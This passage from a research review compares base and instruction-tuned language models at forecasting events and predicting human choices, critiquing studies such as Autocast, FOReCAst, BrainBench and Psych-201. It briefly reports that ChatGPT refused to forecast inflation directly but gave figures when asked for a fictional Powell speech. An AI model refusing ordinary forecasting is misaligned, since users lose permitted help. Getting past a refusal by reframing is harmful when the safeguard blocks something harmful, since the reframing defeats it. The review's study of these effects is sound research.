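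$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12}{0.28}\times\frac{0.18}{0.22}} \approx 0.59$$

Odds of 0.59 correspond to a probability of 37 percent. The correction takes one extra query, and skipping it can make the score much worse. If no ceasefire happens, the forecast of 30 percent has a Brier score of 0.09 and the forecast of 45 percent has a score of 0.20. That gap is several times the margin by which the Claude models that Li and colleagues tested beat the base rate.

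Sempere also considered comparing whole sentences, such as "Putin will be the president of Russia in 2023" and the same sentence with "not" in it. If the first is nine times as probable as the second, the forecast is 90 percent. But the negative sentence has an extra word, which usually makes a sentence less probable, so this method is biased toward the shorter sentence.

The solved examples in the third row establish the format, so that almost all the probability falls on "Yes" or "No". They also make the prompt look like an archive of resolved questions rather than a column of predictions. But they also carry information about the base rate. After a list in which three of four answers are "No", another "No" is a likely continuation of the text, whatever the next question is. This helps when the test questions have a similar base rate and hurts when they don't.

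Assistants seem less sensitive to the prompt, at least to advice about how to reason. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B all scored about 0.217. Three prompts that combined advice about base rates with other instructions, such as to reason step by step, changed the score by at most 0.006, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

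### Asking for a number

A prompt can also end with "Probability in %:" and leave the model to fill in the figure. Sempere found that this did poorly by itself and tried adding a worked example. The example question is whether the Catholic Church will have a schism in 2023. The sample answer starts from two rates: about 40 schisms in 2,000 years, or 2 percent a year, and four in the last hundred years, or 4 percent a year. It uses 3 percent as a baseline, then raises that to 5 percent because the German church is arguing with Rome. The new question follows the example, and the model is meant to answer it in the same form.

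This did somewhat better, though a template built on historical frequency is little help in forecasting a global nuclear war, since there has never been one. It also doesn't answer the commenter Sune's objection, because the model will write whatever number such an analyst would write, good or bad.

### Sampling the news from after the deadline

Counting outcomes in sampled stories, as Sune suggested, avoids that difficulty. The researcher might write the opening of a news report dated 2 March 2026, have the model continue it 100 times, and count the continuations in which a ceasefire is in force. In theory this is the most attractive of the four methods, but it has practical problems.

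Many continuations won't show whether the event happened. Suppose 18 of the 100 reports mention a signed ceasefire, 42 make clear that there is none, and 40 are about something else. Excluding those 40 gives 18 out of 60, or 30 percent. The right figure may be closer to 18 percent, because a ceasefire would be the biggest story of the week, so most reports that don't mention one imply that there was none.

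Sampling also adds noise. With 100 clear-cut continuations and a true model probability of 30 percent, the estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which adds only 0.002 to the expected Brier score. The noise is a bigger problem for rare events. An outcome with a 1 percent chance fails to appear in 100 continuations 37 percent of the time, and a researcher who then reports a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad log score if the outcome occurs.

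The date may be the worst problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the implicit present date of 13 models from the verb tense they associate with different years. On average, the estimates fell within a year of each model's training cutoff. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, whose training data ends in December 2023, the estimate was January 2024. The only past-tense reports about 2026 in that model's training data are fiction, mistakes and scenario exercises, so having it continue such a report probably makes the bias toward dramatic endings worse.

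Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also doesn't cover long continuations, because it requires a model to be able to predict how its report will turn out before writing the first word. A prompt that forces the outcome into the first few words, such as a headline beginning "Ceasefire talks", should come closer to meeting that condition.

The best-known trial of the story method used assistants. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 about events of 2022, which came after the September 2021 training cutoff that OpenAI gave for both models. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times on separate accounts. Some prompts asked for predictions directly, and others asked for a scene set in the future in which someone recounts what has happened.

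ChatGPT-4's scenes predicted the acting Oscars well. Will Smith won Best Actor in all 100 of them, and Jessica Chastain won Best Actress in 42. Direct requests often did worse than random guessing. Neither scenes nor direct requests worked for Best Picture. ChatGPT refused to predict inflation and unemployment when asked directly, but would write a speech in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, read out the monthly figures. Powell's inflation figures were on average comparable to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey, and closer to them than to actual inflation. Telling the model first that Russia had invaded Ukraine made the figures less accurate.

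Much of this improvement came from getting past refusals, which post-training creates and base models don't have. It is also weak evidence about calibration, because a handful of Oscars is far too small a sample, and 100 scenes out of 100 is more certainty about Best Actor than anyone could have justified six months before the ceremony. Preference training makes outputs less varied, so that share may only reflect how repetitive the assistant's stories are. Leakage could also explain the results, although ChatGPT answered none of the questions Pham and Cunningham used to check for it correctly, which covered basketball results, lottery numbers and box-office takings. The paper has also appeared under a title that calls the model "Base ChatGPT", meaning ChatGPT without extra optimisation.

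The finding may not hold even for assistants, since *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that narrative prompts gave worse scores than direct ones.

### GPT-3 on Metaculus

The first well-known trial on forecasting questions was a hobby project. In *Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions* (2022), Mathias Kirk Bonde downloaded every yes-or-no question that had resolved unambiguously on the forecasting site Metaculus, nearly 800, and had GPT-3 write a percentage for each. The prompt described a "very knowledgable and epistemically modest analyst" and listed three events with likelihoods of 43, 64 and 55 percent. It then gave the new event and ended with "Likelihood:".

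GPT-3 produced a readable percentage for 770 questions. Its mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.19 for the Metaculus community. A forecaster who picks each probability at random between 0 and 100 percent also scores 0.33 on average. GPT-3 scored this poorly even though many of the questions had resolved before OpenAI trained it, so its training data may have included the answers.

Bonde suspected that GPT-3 had useful beliefs about the events but could not turn them into percentages. This is plausible because the prompt looks like a page of somebody's guesses, and its three sample percentages have no visible connection with how likely the events were. Nothing in the text would lead a model to continue it with accurate percentages. Bonde had also chosen the prompt mainly because it produced more legible answers, not for accuracy. A commenter proposed comparing GPT-3's probabilities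 for "Yes" and "No" instead, which would have been a much fairer test, but the post does not report trying this.

Bonde's model may not have been a base model. Bonde names only "the most powerful DaVinci engine", and by May 2022 OpenAI offered both the original GPT-3 and instruction-tuned successors under the DaVinci name. The same doubt applies to the GPT-3 model Sempere used. Sempere did compare "Yes" and "No", but judged the model's probabilities "quite mediocre" in February 2023 and gave up on improving them. Sempere's post gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether the probabilities were badly calibrated or just uninformative.

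### Autocast

Zou, Xiao and colleagues, in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), noted the leakage in Bonde's experiment and built a dataset, Autocast, to prevent it. Autocast has 6,707 questions from three public forecasting sites, Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. The test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The dataset comes with more than 200 gigabytes of dated news articles, so a model can be given only those published before a question closed. The team rewrote some of the yes-or-no questions in the negative so that always answering "No" would be right half the time.

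These are the results for the largest version of each model, except that FiD Temporal did better on yes-or-no questions at its middle size (63.8 percent):

| Forecaster | What it had to go on | Yes-or-no accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 50.0% | 22.1% |
| UnifiedQA | Question only | 54.9% | 25.1% |
| T5 | Question only, after training on past forecasting questions | 60.0% | 26.8% |
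| FiD Static | The same training, plus ten news articles | 65.4% | 35.8% |
| FiD Temporal | Similar training, plus one article a day | 62.9% | 36.9% |
| Human crowd | Whatever the forecasters could find | 92.4% | 81.0% |

The crowd's lead is somewhat overstated, because its figures come from the final forecast before each question closed, when the outcome was often nearly clear. Even so, the models were far behind. On yes-or-no questions, T5 scored 10 points above chance after training on past questions, and FiD Static, which adds news articles to T5, scored only about 5 points higher than T5. The articles helped more on multiple-choice questions, where T5 scored about 5 points above chance and FiD Static scored another 9 points higher.

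Autocast contains no test of a base model, though people sometimes cite it as early evidence about raw language models. Of the models it tests, UnifiedQA's developers had already trained it on many question-answering tasks, and Zou and colleagues fine-tuned the rest on past forecasting questions. One of the fine-tuned models includes GPT-2, which started as a base model but was trained to output the average of the crowd's forecast and the actual outcome. The results table also scores accuracy, not probabilities. The paper's calibration experiments use a separate dataset of numerical facts, such as answers to trivia and arithmetic problems, and involve no forecasting.

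### The 2025 log-probability study

Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, seem from the title to have done what the commenter on Bonde's post had suggested. They did something else, and with an assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their system asks GPT-4o for a percentage and looks at all the numbers it might have written, not just the one it chose. The forecast is the average of these numbers $P_i$, weighted by their token probabilities $e^{w_i}$:

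$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_i e^{w_i}P_i}{\sum_i e^{w_i}}$$

If GPT-4o has a 60 percent chance of writing "70", a 30 percent chance of writing "60" and a 10 percent chance of writing "80", the forecast is the weighted average, 68 percent. These token probabilities describe which number the model will write, so the method smooths the stated forecast but does not replace it with the model's probability of "Yes".

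In February 2024, the system wrote its own 150 questions on 15 topics, and Soru and Marshall checked the outcomes that October. They dropped events that had already happened, used half the rest to fit a recalibration rule, and tested the system on the other half, 72 forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. The comparison gives no evidence about base models, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from the log probabilities, because the system also had recent news and trend data, as well as the recalibration rule.

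### FOReCAst: two matched pairs

The one remaining direct comparison comes from Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025). In *Introducing FORECAST*, they tested 16 models, including two matched pairs from the Allen Institute's OLMo series, on questions from Metaculus. For each model, they used only questions that resolved after its knowledge cutoff, which left 188 yes-or-no questions for the first pair and 145 for the second.

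| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Reported Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (base) | 188 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 188 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B (base) | 145 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 145 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The instruction-tuned version scored better in both pairs, by a wide margin in the first. Taken at face value, this contradicts the expectation that base models forecast better. Yuan and colleagues see potential benefits from instruction tuning, but add that the sample is small and the gains "may not be statistically robust". There are also stronger reasons for caution than the small sample.

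All four scores are much worse than 0.25, the ordinary Brier score for answering 50 percent every time. Li and colleagues asked a different 7-billion-parameter assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for probabilities on about 1,500 prediction-market questions. It scored 0.234, which was still worse than always forecasting the base rate. Small models are poor forecasters, but scores of 0.4 and 0.8 suggest that something besides poor forecasting is involved.

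The prompt format is one possible explanation for the base models' results. Each prompt contained a single solved example, about whether astronomers would confirm alien megastructures around a particular star, with the answer "No". The instruction-tuned models were also told to answer "Yes" or "No". The base models got only the example, so nothing in their prompt showed that "Yes" was a possible answer. Llama-3.1-8B, another base model in the study, had an accuracy of 0.08, and Yuan and colleagues found malformed answers in its outputs, such as long strings of zeros.

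OLMo-7B may have had the same trouble. Its accuracy of 0.21 is far below chance, and a simple bias toward one answer doesn't fit its scores. Because most of the questions resolved no, a model that always said "Yes" could have an accuracy that low, but its F1 score would be 0.35, and the paper reports 0.17 for OLMo-7B. The F1 score combines the share of "Yes" answers that are right with the share of yes outcomes that the model predicts correctly. Together, the accuracy and F1 score imply that about 15 of OLMo-7B's roughly 39 correct answers were "Yes" and the rest "No". A large number of unusable outputs marked as wrong would fit these figures, although the paper doesn't report how many there were. Comparing the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" would have avoided the problem.

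The study's measure of confidence also distorts the results. The model wrote ten outputs for each question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest average log-probability over all its tokens. This average mixes the probability of the answer with that of brackets, quotation marks and any text after the answer, which base models often produce. Choosing the most confident of ten outputs also favours overconfidence. Yuan and colleagues tried other rules on one base model, Llama-7B, and its score fell from 0.52 to 0.29 when they averaged the raw confidences of the outputs that agreed, with almost no change in accuracy. That difference of 0.23, which came from an arbitrary choice about how to combine outputs, is much larger than the 0.03 difference between the two OLMo-2 models.

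### Can the reported scores be right?

The Brier scores in FOReCAst are not meant to be ordinary ones. Instead of comparing the forecast with the outcome, Yuan and colleagues compare the model's confidence with a "gold confidence" that they derive from the final Metaculus crowd forecast. If the crowd gave the correct outcome a probability of $P$, the gold confidence is

$$C_{\text{gold}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln P-\ln 0.5}{\ln 2}\right) = \sigma(\log_2 2P), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

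and the score is the average of $(C_{\text{pred}}-C_{\text{gold}})^2$. When the crowd is certain and right, $P = 1$ and the gold confidence is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, its highest possible value. When the crowd is at 50 percent, it is 0.5.

This limits how bad a score can be. Where the crowd favoured the correct outcome, the gold confidence is between 0.5 and 0.73, so a model's confidence can differ from it by at most 0.73, and the squared error can't exceed 0.53. To average 0.82, a model would have to be completely confident on every question while the gold confidence was around 0.09, which means the crowd gave the correct outcome only about a 10 percent chance. The 0.99 that the paper reports for Llama-3.1-8B would require the crowd to have given the correct outcome about a 1 percent chance.

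Metaculus crowds are much more accurate than that. In Autocast, which draws partly on the same site, the crowd's final forecast favoured the right answer 92 percent of the time. So the published formula, applied to confidences between 0 and 1, can't have produced the score of 0.82 on any plausible set of questions. The paper also defines confidence as an average log-probability, which is never above zero, although the formula requires a number from 0 to 1. It mentions normalisation but doesn't give the conversion.

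Even if computed correctly, the score would be a poor measure of forecasting skill because the formula doesn't use the model's answer. A model that answers "No" with 73 percent confidence gets a perfect score if the event happened and the crowd was sure it would. A constant forecast of 50 percent would score at most 0.05 on questions where the crowd leaned the right way, so comparing the four OLMo scores with 0.25 understates how bad they are by the paper's own measure.

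The numbers seem more likely to be ordinary Brier scores. If a model is almost certain of every answer, and each answer counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, its Brier score is about one minus its accuracy. Several models fit this closely. GPT-2 has an accuracy of 0.58 and a score of 0.42, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct has 0.59 and 0.41. The first OLMo pair differs by 0.44 in both accuracy and score. Other rows fit badly, such as GPT-2 XL with 0.67 and 0.45, so this is only a guess.

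If the guess is right, the first pair gives no separate information about calibration, because the difference in score only reflects the difference in accuracy, which is probably due in large part to malformed answers. The second pair is a little more informative. Scores of 0.44 and 0.41 would mean that the OLMo-2 base model was typically about 95 percent confident and right half the time, while its instruction-tuned version was nearly 100 percent confident and right 59 percent of the time. Both would be severely overconfident, by similar amounts.

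The instruction-tuned OLMo-2 answered about 12 more of the 145 questions correctly than the base version, and two equally skilled models would differ by that much fairly often. It also isn't clear that either version was forecasting. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an accuracy of 0.68 and the best score in the study, 0.25, and its F1 score implies that all but about two of its correct answers were "No". Answering "No" every time would therefore have been right on about two-thirds of the questions or more, and both OLMo-2 models were less accurate than that. Bloom-7b1, an older base model, scored 0.30, better than either of the instruction-tuned OLMo models.

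Yuan and colleagues also report scores on larger sets that include events from before the models' cutoffs. On the largest, with about 400 yes-or-no questions, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.50 and its instruction-tuned version 0.40. The instruction-tuned version again did better, and by a wider margin, but the models may have read about many of these outcomes, so it may just have been better at recalling them. The study's questions about dates and quantities can't settle the matter either. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct did better than its base version on the four questions about dates and had mixed results on the 20 about quantities.

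FOReCAst therefore gives no good reason to think that instruction tuning improves probability forecasts. It better supports the practical point that a base model with one example in its prompt may fail to produce a usable forecast. Anyone who wants to forecast with a base model has to solve that problem first, whereas an assistant's developer has largely solved it already.

### Newer candidates

We found no newer comparison of a matched pair on resolved forecasting questions. In the closest recent comparisons of matched pairs, the models had to predict human behaviour, such as the results of experiments.

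Some papers look like counterexamples because of how they use the word "base". *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) applies the term "pretrained base model" to Qwen3-32B, which is already post-trained. It reports that training on outcomes lowered the model's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.198 on questions about whether risks disclosed by companies would materialise. The two Qwen2.5 models that Li and colleagues call "checkpoints" are both instruction-tuned.

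The two Qwen2.5 models would suit a proper test, because Alibaba has published base versions of both. Such a test would need many questions. With about 1,500 questions, Li and colleagues could distinguish two Claude models whose Brier scores differed by 0.009, but not two that differed by 0.004. With 145 questions, as in the OLMo-2 comparison, random error would be about three times as large, so the test could not detect a difference much below 0.03, even between models as steady as the Claude models.

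Models trained only on text up to a set date are also promising candidates, because their developers know exactly what the training data leaves out. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the ChronoGPT series. The first model was trained only on text written before 2000, and the training data for later models extends to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added instruction-tuned versions, so each cutoff date could in principle supply a matched pair of base and instruction-tuned models, with years of later, resolved questions to test them on.

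The tests of ChronoGPT-Instruct on later events check for leakage. The models were right 76 times out of 80 about major events before their cutoffs, and never right about presidents and major events after them. This is reassuring about leakage, but the test doesn't measure forecasting skill, because it counts only the single name or event that the model produces. A model that gave the eventual president a 30 percent chance and somebody else 40 percent would fail, although 30 percent might have been an excellent forecast at the time. Reading off the probabilities that the base and instruction-tuned versions assign to "Yes" and "No", on questions from the years after each cutoff, would come much closer to the missing experiment.

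## Base models and their tuned versions at predicting experiments and human choices

Predicting experimental results and human choices is close to forecasting, and researchers have compared base models with their post-trained versions much more thoroughly on these two tasks than on forecasting real events. The base models did better in most of these studies. Whether that advantage would carry over to real events depends on what each study scored and how the researchers obtained the models' predictions.

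### Picking out the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called BrainBench. Each of its 200 items pairs an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 with a copy in which a neuroscientist changed the result but left the background and methods alone. The change might replace "decreases" with "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions. The test-taker has to pick the original.

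The models did not answer a question. For each version of the abstract, Luo and colleagues computed the perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens. The exponent is the average pretraining loss per token, so perplexity is low when the model gives high probability to the words in the text. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to an even choice among eight tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's prediction.

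On average, the 15 models picked the original abstract 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscience experts. The models included six matched pairs from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, in which the chat and instruction-tuned versions were about 3 percentage points less accurate than their base models. The average gap was more than five times its standard error (t(5) = 5.38) and about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.77), so the direction of the effect is fairly secure for these models. But 3 points is only six abstracts out of 200, and all six pairs were tested on the same abstracts.

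Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation hinders scientific inference, but their method can't distinguish this from another explanation. Pretraining minimises perplexity on text like these abstracts, while post-training moves a model toward writing like an assistant. A chat model could therefore know just as much neuroscience as its base model and still do worse because its word probabilities no longer fit scientific prose as well.

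Later work hasn't overturned the result, but it makes the test look less like forecasting. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models do equally well on forward and backward scientific text. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same on BrainBench for GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience papers, and these models rivalled or beat the human experts. A model that processes an abstract backward gets the conclusion before the methods, so it isn't predicting a result from a description of an experiment. The perplexity method seems to measure how well the parts of an abstract fit together.

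BrainBench also doesn't test whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Luo and colleagues sorted the items by the difference in perplexity between the two versions of each abstract and found that accuracy rose with the difference. They call this calibration, but they didn't assign a probability to any item. One could derive probabilities from the perplexities, but the study doesn't test whether they would be accurate. For example, if two 250-token abstracts have perplexities of 8.0 and 8.1, the model gives the first about 22 times the total probability of the second, which would make it 96 percent likely to be the original.

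### Decisions in repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families at predicting 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. A few pairs are loose matches, such as a Python-specialised CodeLlama paired with the general instruction-tuned version.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends products of varying quality to a buyer over 20 rounds. In the negotiation game, players negotiate the price of a single good. The remaining decisions come from ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, two standard games in which each player has two options.

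Each prompt gave the rules and the transcript, stopping just before a decision. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject", much as a forecaster would compare "Yes" and "No". They scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and what people did. Base models had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons.

In each cell of this table, the first number is wins for base models and the second is wins for post-trained models. The totals vary because some pairs failed a quality filter.

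| Type of decision | Whole game | First or only round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81–13 | | |
| One-shot two-option games | | 14–57 | |
| Choices between lotteries | | 28–62 | |

The headline ratio of 9.7 to 1 depends partly on the filter, which removed pairs in which either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on the permitted answers, and pairs in which neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without the filter, base models still won a large majority of comparisons, 380 to 100, but the ratio was only 3.8 to 1.

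The prompt format doesn't explain base models' advantage. In the main comparison, only the post-trained models received a chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when neither model had the template and 5.3 to 1 when both did. They also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts. One wording explicitly asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, so the post-trained models weren't losing merely because the usual prompt seemed to ask for their own choice.

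Base models needed a rigidly formatted prompt, though. The standard one ended partway through a line of structured data, with a blank where the decision should go. When Shapira and colleagues replaced this with a looser ending such as "Answer:", the probability that the base models gave to the permitted answers fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. This makes it more plausible that formatting hurt the base models' results in FOReCAst.

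Correlation gives no direct evidence about a forecaster's calibration, because it is unaffected if every probability is too high by the same amount. It can also fall when post-training pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1 without changing their order, which recalibration could fix. In some pairs, however, overconfidence alone is very unlikely to explain the drop. For Llama 3 70B in the bargaining game, the correlation was 0.35 for the base model and −0.36 for the assistant, which tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to offers that people rejected. The base models were not especially good in absolute terms either, since only four of the 480 possible comparisons included a model with a correlation of 0.5 or more.

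The advantage reverses when there is no history of earlier rounds. Post-trained models won 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on choices between lotteries. The target also differs in those two datasets, where models predict the share of people who chose an option rather than one person's decision, as in the repeated games. But post-trained models also won the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, where the target is the same as in later rounds, so the history does seem to matter. Shapira and colleagues leave the reason open. Pretraining may teach a model more about how people retaliate and build trust, or base models may be better at continuing a pattern already visible in the transcript.

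### Millions of responses from psychology experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure much closer to a forecast score. Its dataset, Psych-201, consists of written transcripts of psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. The tasks include gambling, memory tests, moral dilemmas and judging whether a string of letters is a word. The measure is the log score of the probability that the model gave each response, based on everything earlier in the session, so it rewards both calibration and discrimination.

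Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, and the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at d = 0.11 for instruction tuning and d = 0.14 for reasoning training. A d of 0.11 means the average gap is about a ninth of the standard deviation of scores within an experiment.

The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also got better at predicting people over the same generations. This is some evidence that, at least in the Qwen family, recent base models have kept their advantage over assistants despite having more assistant-like text in their training data.

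Post-trained models may score worse partly because they are more deterministic than people, which the log score penalizes heavily. Binz and colleagues conclude that this is not the only cause. If it were, the post-trained model's top-ranked response would still be right as often as the base model's, but on the experiments with a fixed set of options, it was right less often. So post-training also changes which response the model ranks first. The test doesn't show how much of the difference in scores comes from determinism.

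This finding matters for comparing base models with assistants because recalibration can correct overconfidence but not a scrambled ranking. If rankings were also scrambled for real events, the base model's advantage would be larger than the calibration plots suggest.

Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training data, it improved by d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience journal articles, which raised its BrainBench accuracy from 83 to 86 percent, a gain about as large as the average loss from chat training. Both models were trained to predict what people had done or written, so the harm in ordinary post-training probably comes from what it rewards rather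 than from additional training itself.

### Opinion surveys, and asking in words

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, had models predict how groups of Americans would answer opinion surveys. They compared each model's probabilities for the answer letters with the share of the group that chose each answer. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, probability has to move along the ordered answers to turn one distribution into the other. A lower distance means a more accurate prediction.

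| Predictor | Pew surveys (OpinionQA) | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model after training on other survey results | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model after the same training | 0.109 | 0.148 |

The chat model did very poorly because it often put most of its probability on a single letter, such as A. The base model did better mainly because it spread its probability across the answers. It scored barely better than giving every answer equal probability, which requires no knowledge of public opinion. After Suh and colleagues fine-tuned both models on real survey results, the gap almost vanished on the Pew questions and shrank a great deal on the other set. Most of whatever chat training had damaged could therefore be recovered, at least in this one small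 model.

All of these studies read token probabilities from the post-trained models, which is not how people usually get a probability from an assistant. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used token probabilities for base models but asked post-trained models to write out a percentage for every option, after finding that post-trained models did much better this way. The questions came from 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and similar tasks. A score of 0 means a prediction is no better than giving every option equal probability, and 100 means it matches the human distribution perfectly.

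Under these conditions, post-trained models with more than 10 billion parameters generally scored higher than their base versions. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after instruction tuning. Centaur scored 8.5 and the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 16.6, both higher than their shared base model. No model did especially well, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

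Base models kept an advantage only on questions where opinion was most divided. Across 13 matched pairs, post-training helped by up to 40 points when people largely agreed, and the gain shrank as disagreement grew. It became a loss above a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a question with two answers means a split more even than roughly 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues estimated that post-training gained 6.5 points directly, probably by making models better at following instructions, and lost 1.7 by making their predicted distributions too narrow.

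*SimBench* is serious evidence against a simple reading of the other studies. It doesn't refute them, because it uses different data and scoring, and it changes the elicitation method along with the model. But someone choosing a forecaster can use whichever method works best for each model, so the *SimBench* comparison is more practical.

### Approved behaviour and actual behaviour

Shapira and colleagues explain their results by a "normative bias": post-training leads models to predict the behaviour that people approve of instead of the behaviour they actually show. The mechanism is easy to see in the mathematics of preference training. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, start with a model that perfectly matches the distribution of human responses, $p_H$. If raters give response $y$ in situation $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$, and $\beta$ is again the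 penalty for drift, then the best policy is

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_H(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This equals $p_H$ only if the raters like every response equally. Any real preference therefore moves the model away from what people do.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues also tested this on answers that people wrote and voted on at Reddit and Stack Exchange. They fine-tuned two assistants on these answers, either counting every answer equally or giving more weight to the popular ones. Weighting by popularity lowered the probability that the models gave to unseen human answers. Weighting toward the *unpopular* answers also lowered it, as did all 40 runs with randomly shuffled weights. This is good evidence that any reward other than imitation makes a model worse at imitation, but weaker evidence that approval in particular is the cause.

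Another difficulty with the games is that "normative" can mean either socially approved or rational. Shapira and colleagues tested for rationality by comparing predictions with each one-shot game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices in these games also followed the equilibrium fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.62, which helps explain why the post-trained models predicted them better. But the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other, and raters are unlikely to reward an assistant for recommending that.

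The evidence therefore supports a shift toward textbook answers more strongly than a shift toward nice ones. Consistent with this, Binz and colleagues found some of the largest gaps in reasoning tasks, where people rely on rules of thumb and reasoning training rewards the correct answer. In the bargaining and negotiation games, the base models still came out ahead, by 100 wins to 6, when the models were told to act selfishly. That is a little surprising if the post-trained models' only problem was assuming that people are fair.

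Yuan, Lin and colleagues extend their argument to training that rewards correctness, which would move a model away from the human distribution if it had previously matched people's answers, mistakes included. That would make the model a worse stand-in for a survey respondent, but not necessarily a worse forecaster, as GPT-4's gains on TruthfulQA suggested.

### From choices to events

Some real events are much like the decisions in these datasets. Whether a leader accepts an offer is one person's choice, and if 70 percent of people in that position would accept, 70 percent is a reasonable forecast. Peace talks also have a history of offers, threats and broken promises, so they resemble the repeated games more than the one-shot ones. A base model probably has its best chance of beating an assistant here. But unlike players in an online game, a leader also has to get the deal past a cabinet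 or an army.

It is also unclear whether models can predict what a particular person will do. Binz and colleagues gave models details about each participant, such as age, nationality and answers to questionnaires, but this made almost no difference to the predictions (d between −0.02 and 0.02). A head of state might be easier to predict, since the training text contains far more about them than about an anonymous volunteer.

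Most forecasting questions depend on many choices at once, so a good model of individuals isn't enough. Suppose a model correctly expects 52 percent of voters to choose a candidate in a two-way race, with a standard error of 2 points. The candidate's chance of winning is then about 84 percent. To get from the expected vote share to the chance of winning, the forecaster has to know how the votes are counted and how far such estimates usually miss. Neither Psych-201 nor the survey data tests whether a model can do this.

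Forecasting real events also differs from predicting experiments because the event may not happen before the deadline. In an experiment, the participant always responds, and the model only has to predict which response. For a question like the one about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, the usual outcome is that nothing happens in time. A model could be excellent at predicting how negotiators behave and still forecast badly because it overestimates how often anyone signs a formal agreement within three months. The base rate in BrainBench is also artificial, since exactly one abstract in each pair is real.

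A base model's more varied outputs don't by themselves mean better probabilities. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) had two versions of Qwen3-14B answer 200 questions ten times each and grouped the answers to each question by how many word pairs they shared. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups per question on average, and the instruction-tuned version's formed 3.58. A forecaster who samples news reports from a model and counts the outcomes needs variety. But these questions were factual, so ten different answers couldn't all be right, and the grouping counts differences in wording as well as in substance.

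*SimBench* also doesn't show that base models are better on uncertain events, because its entropy measures how much people disagree, not how uncertain an outcome is. The public may be evenly split on whether a law is a good idea even when the law is almost certain to pass.

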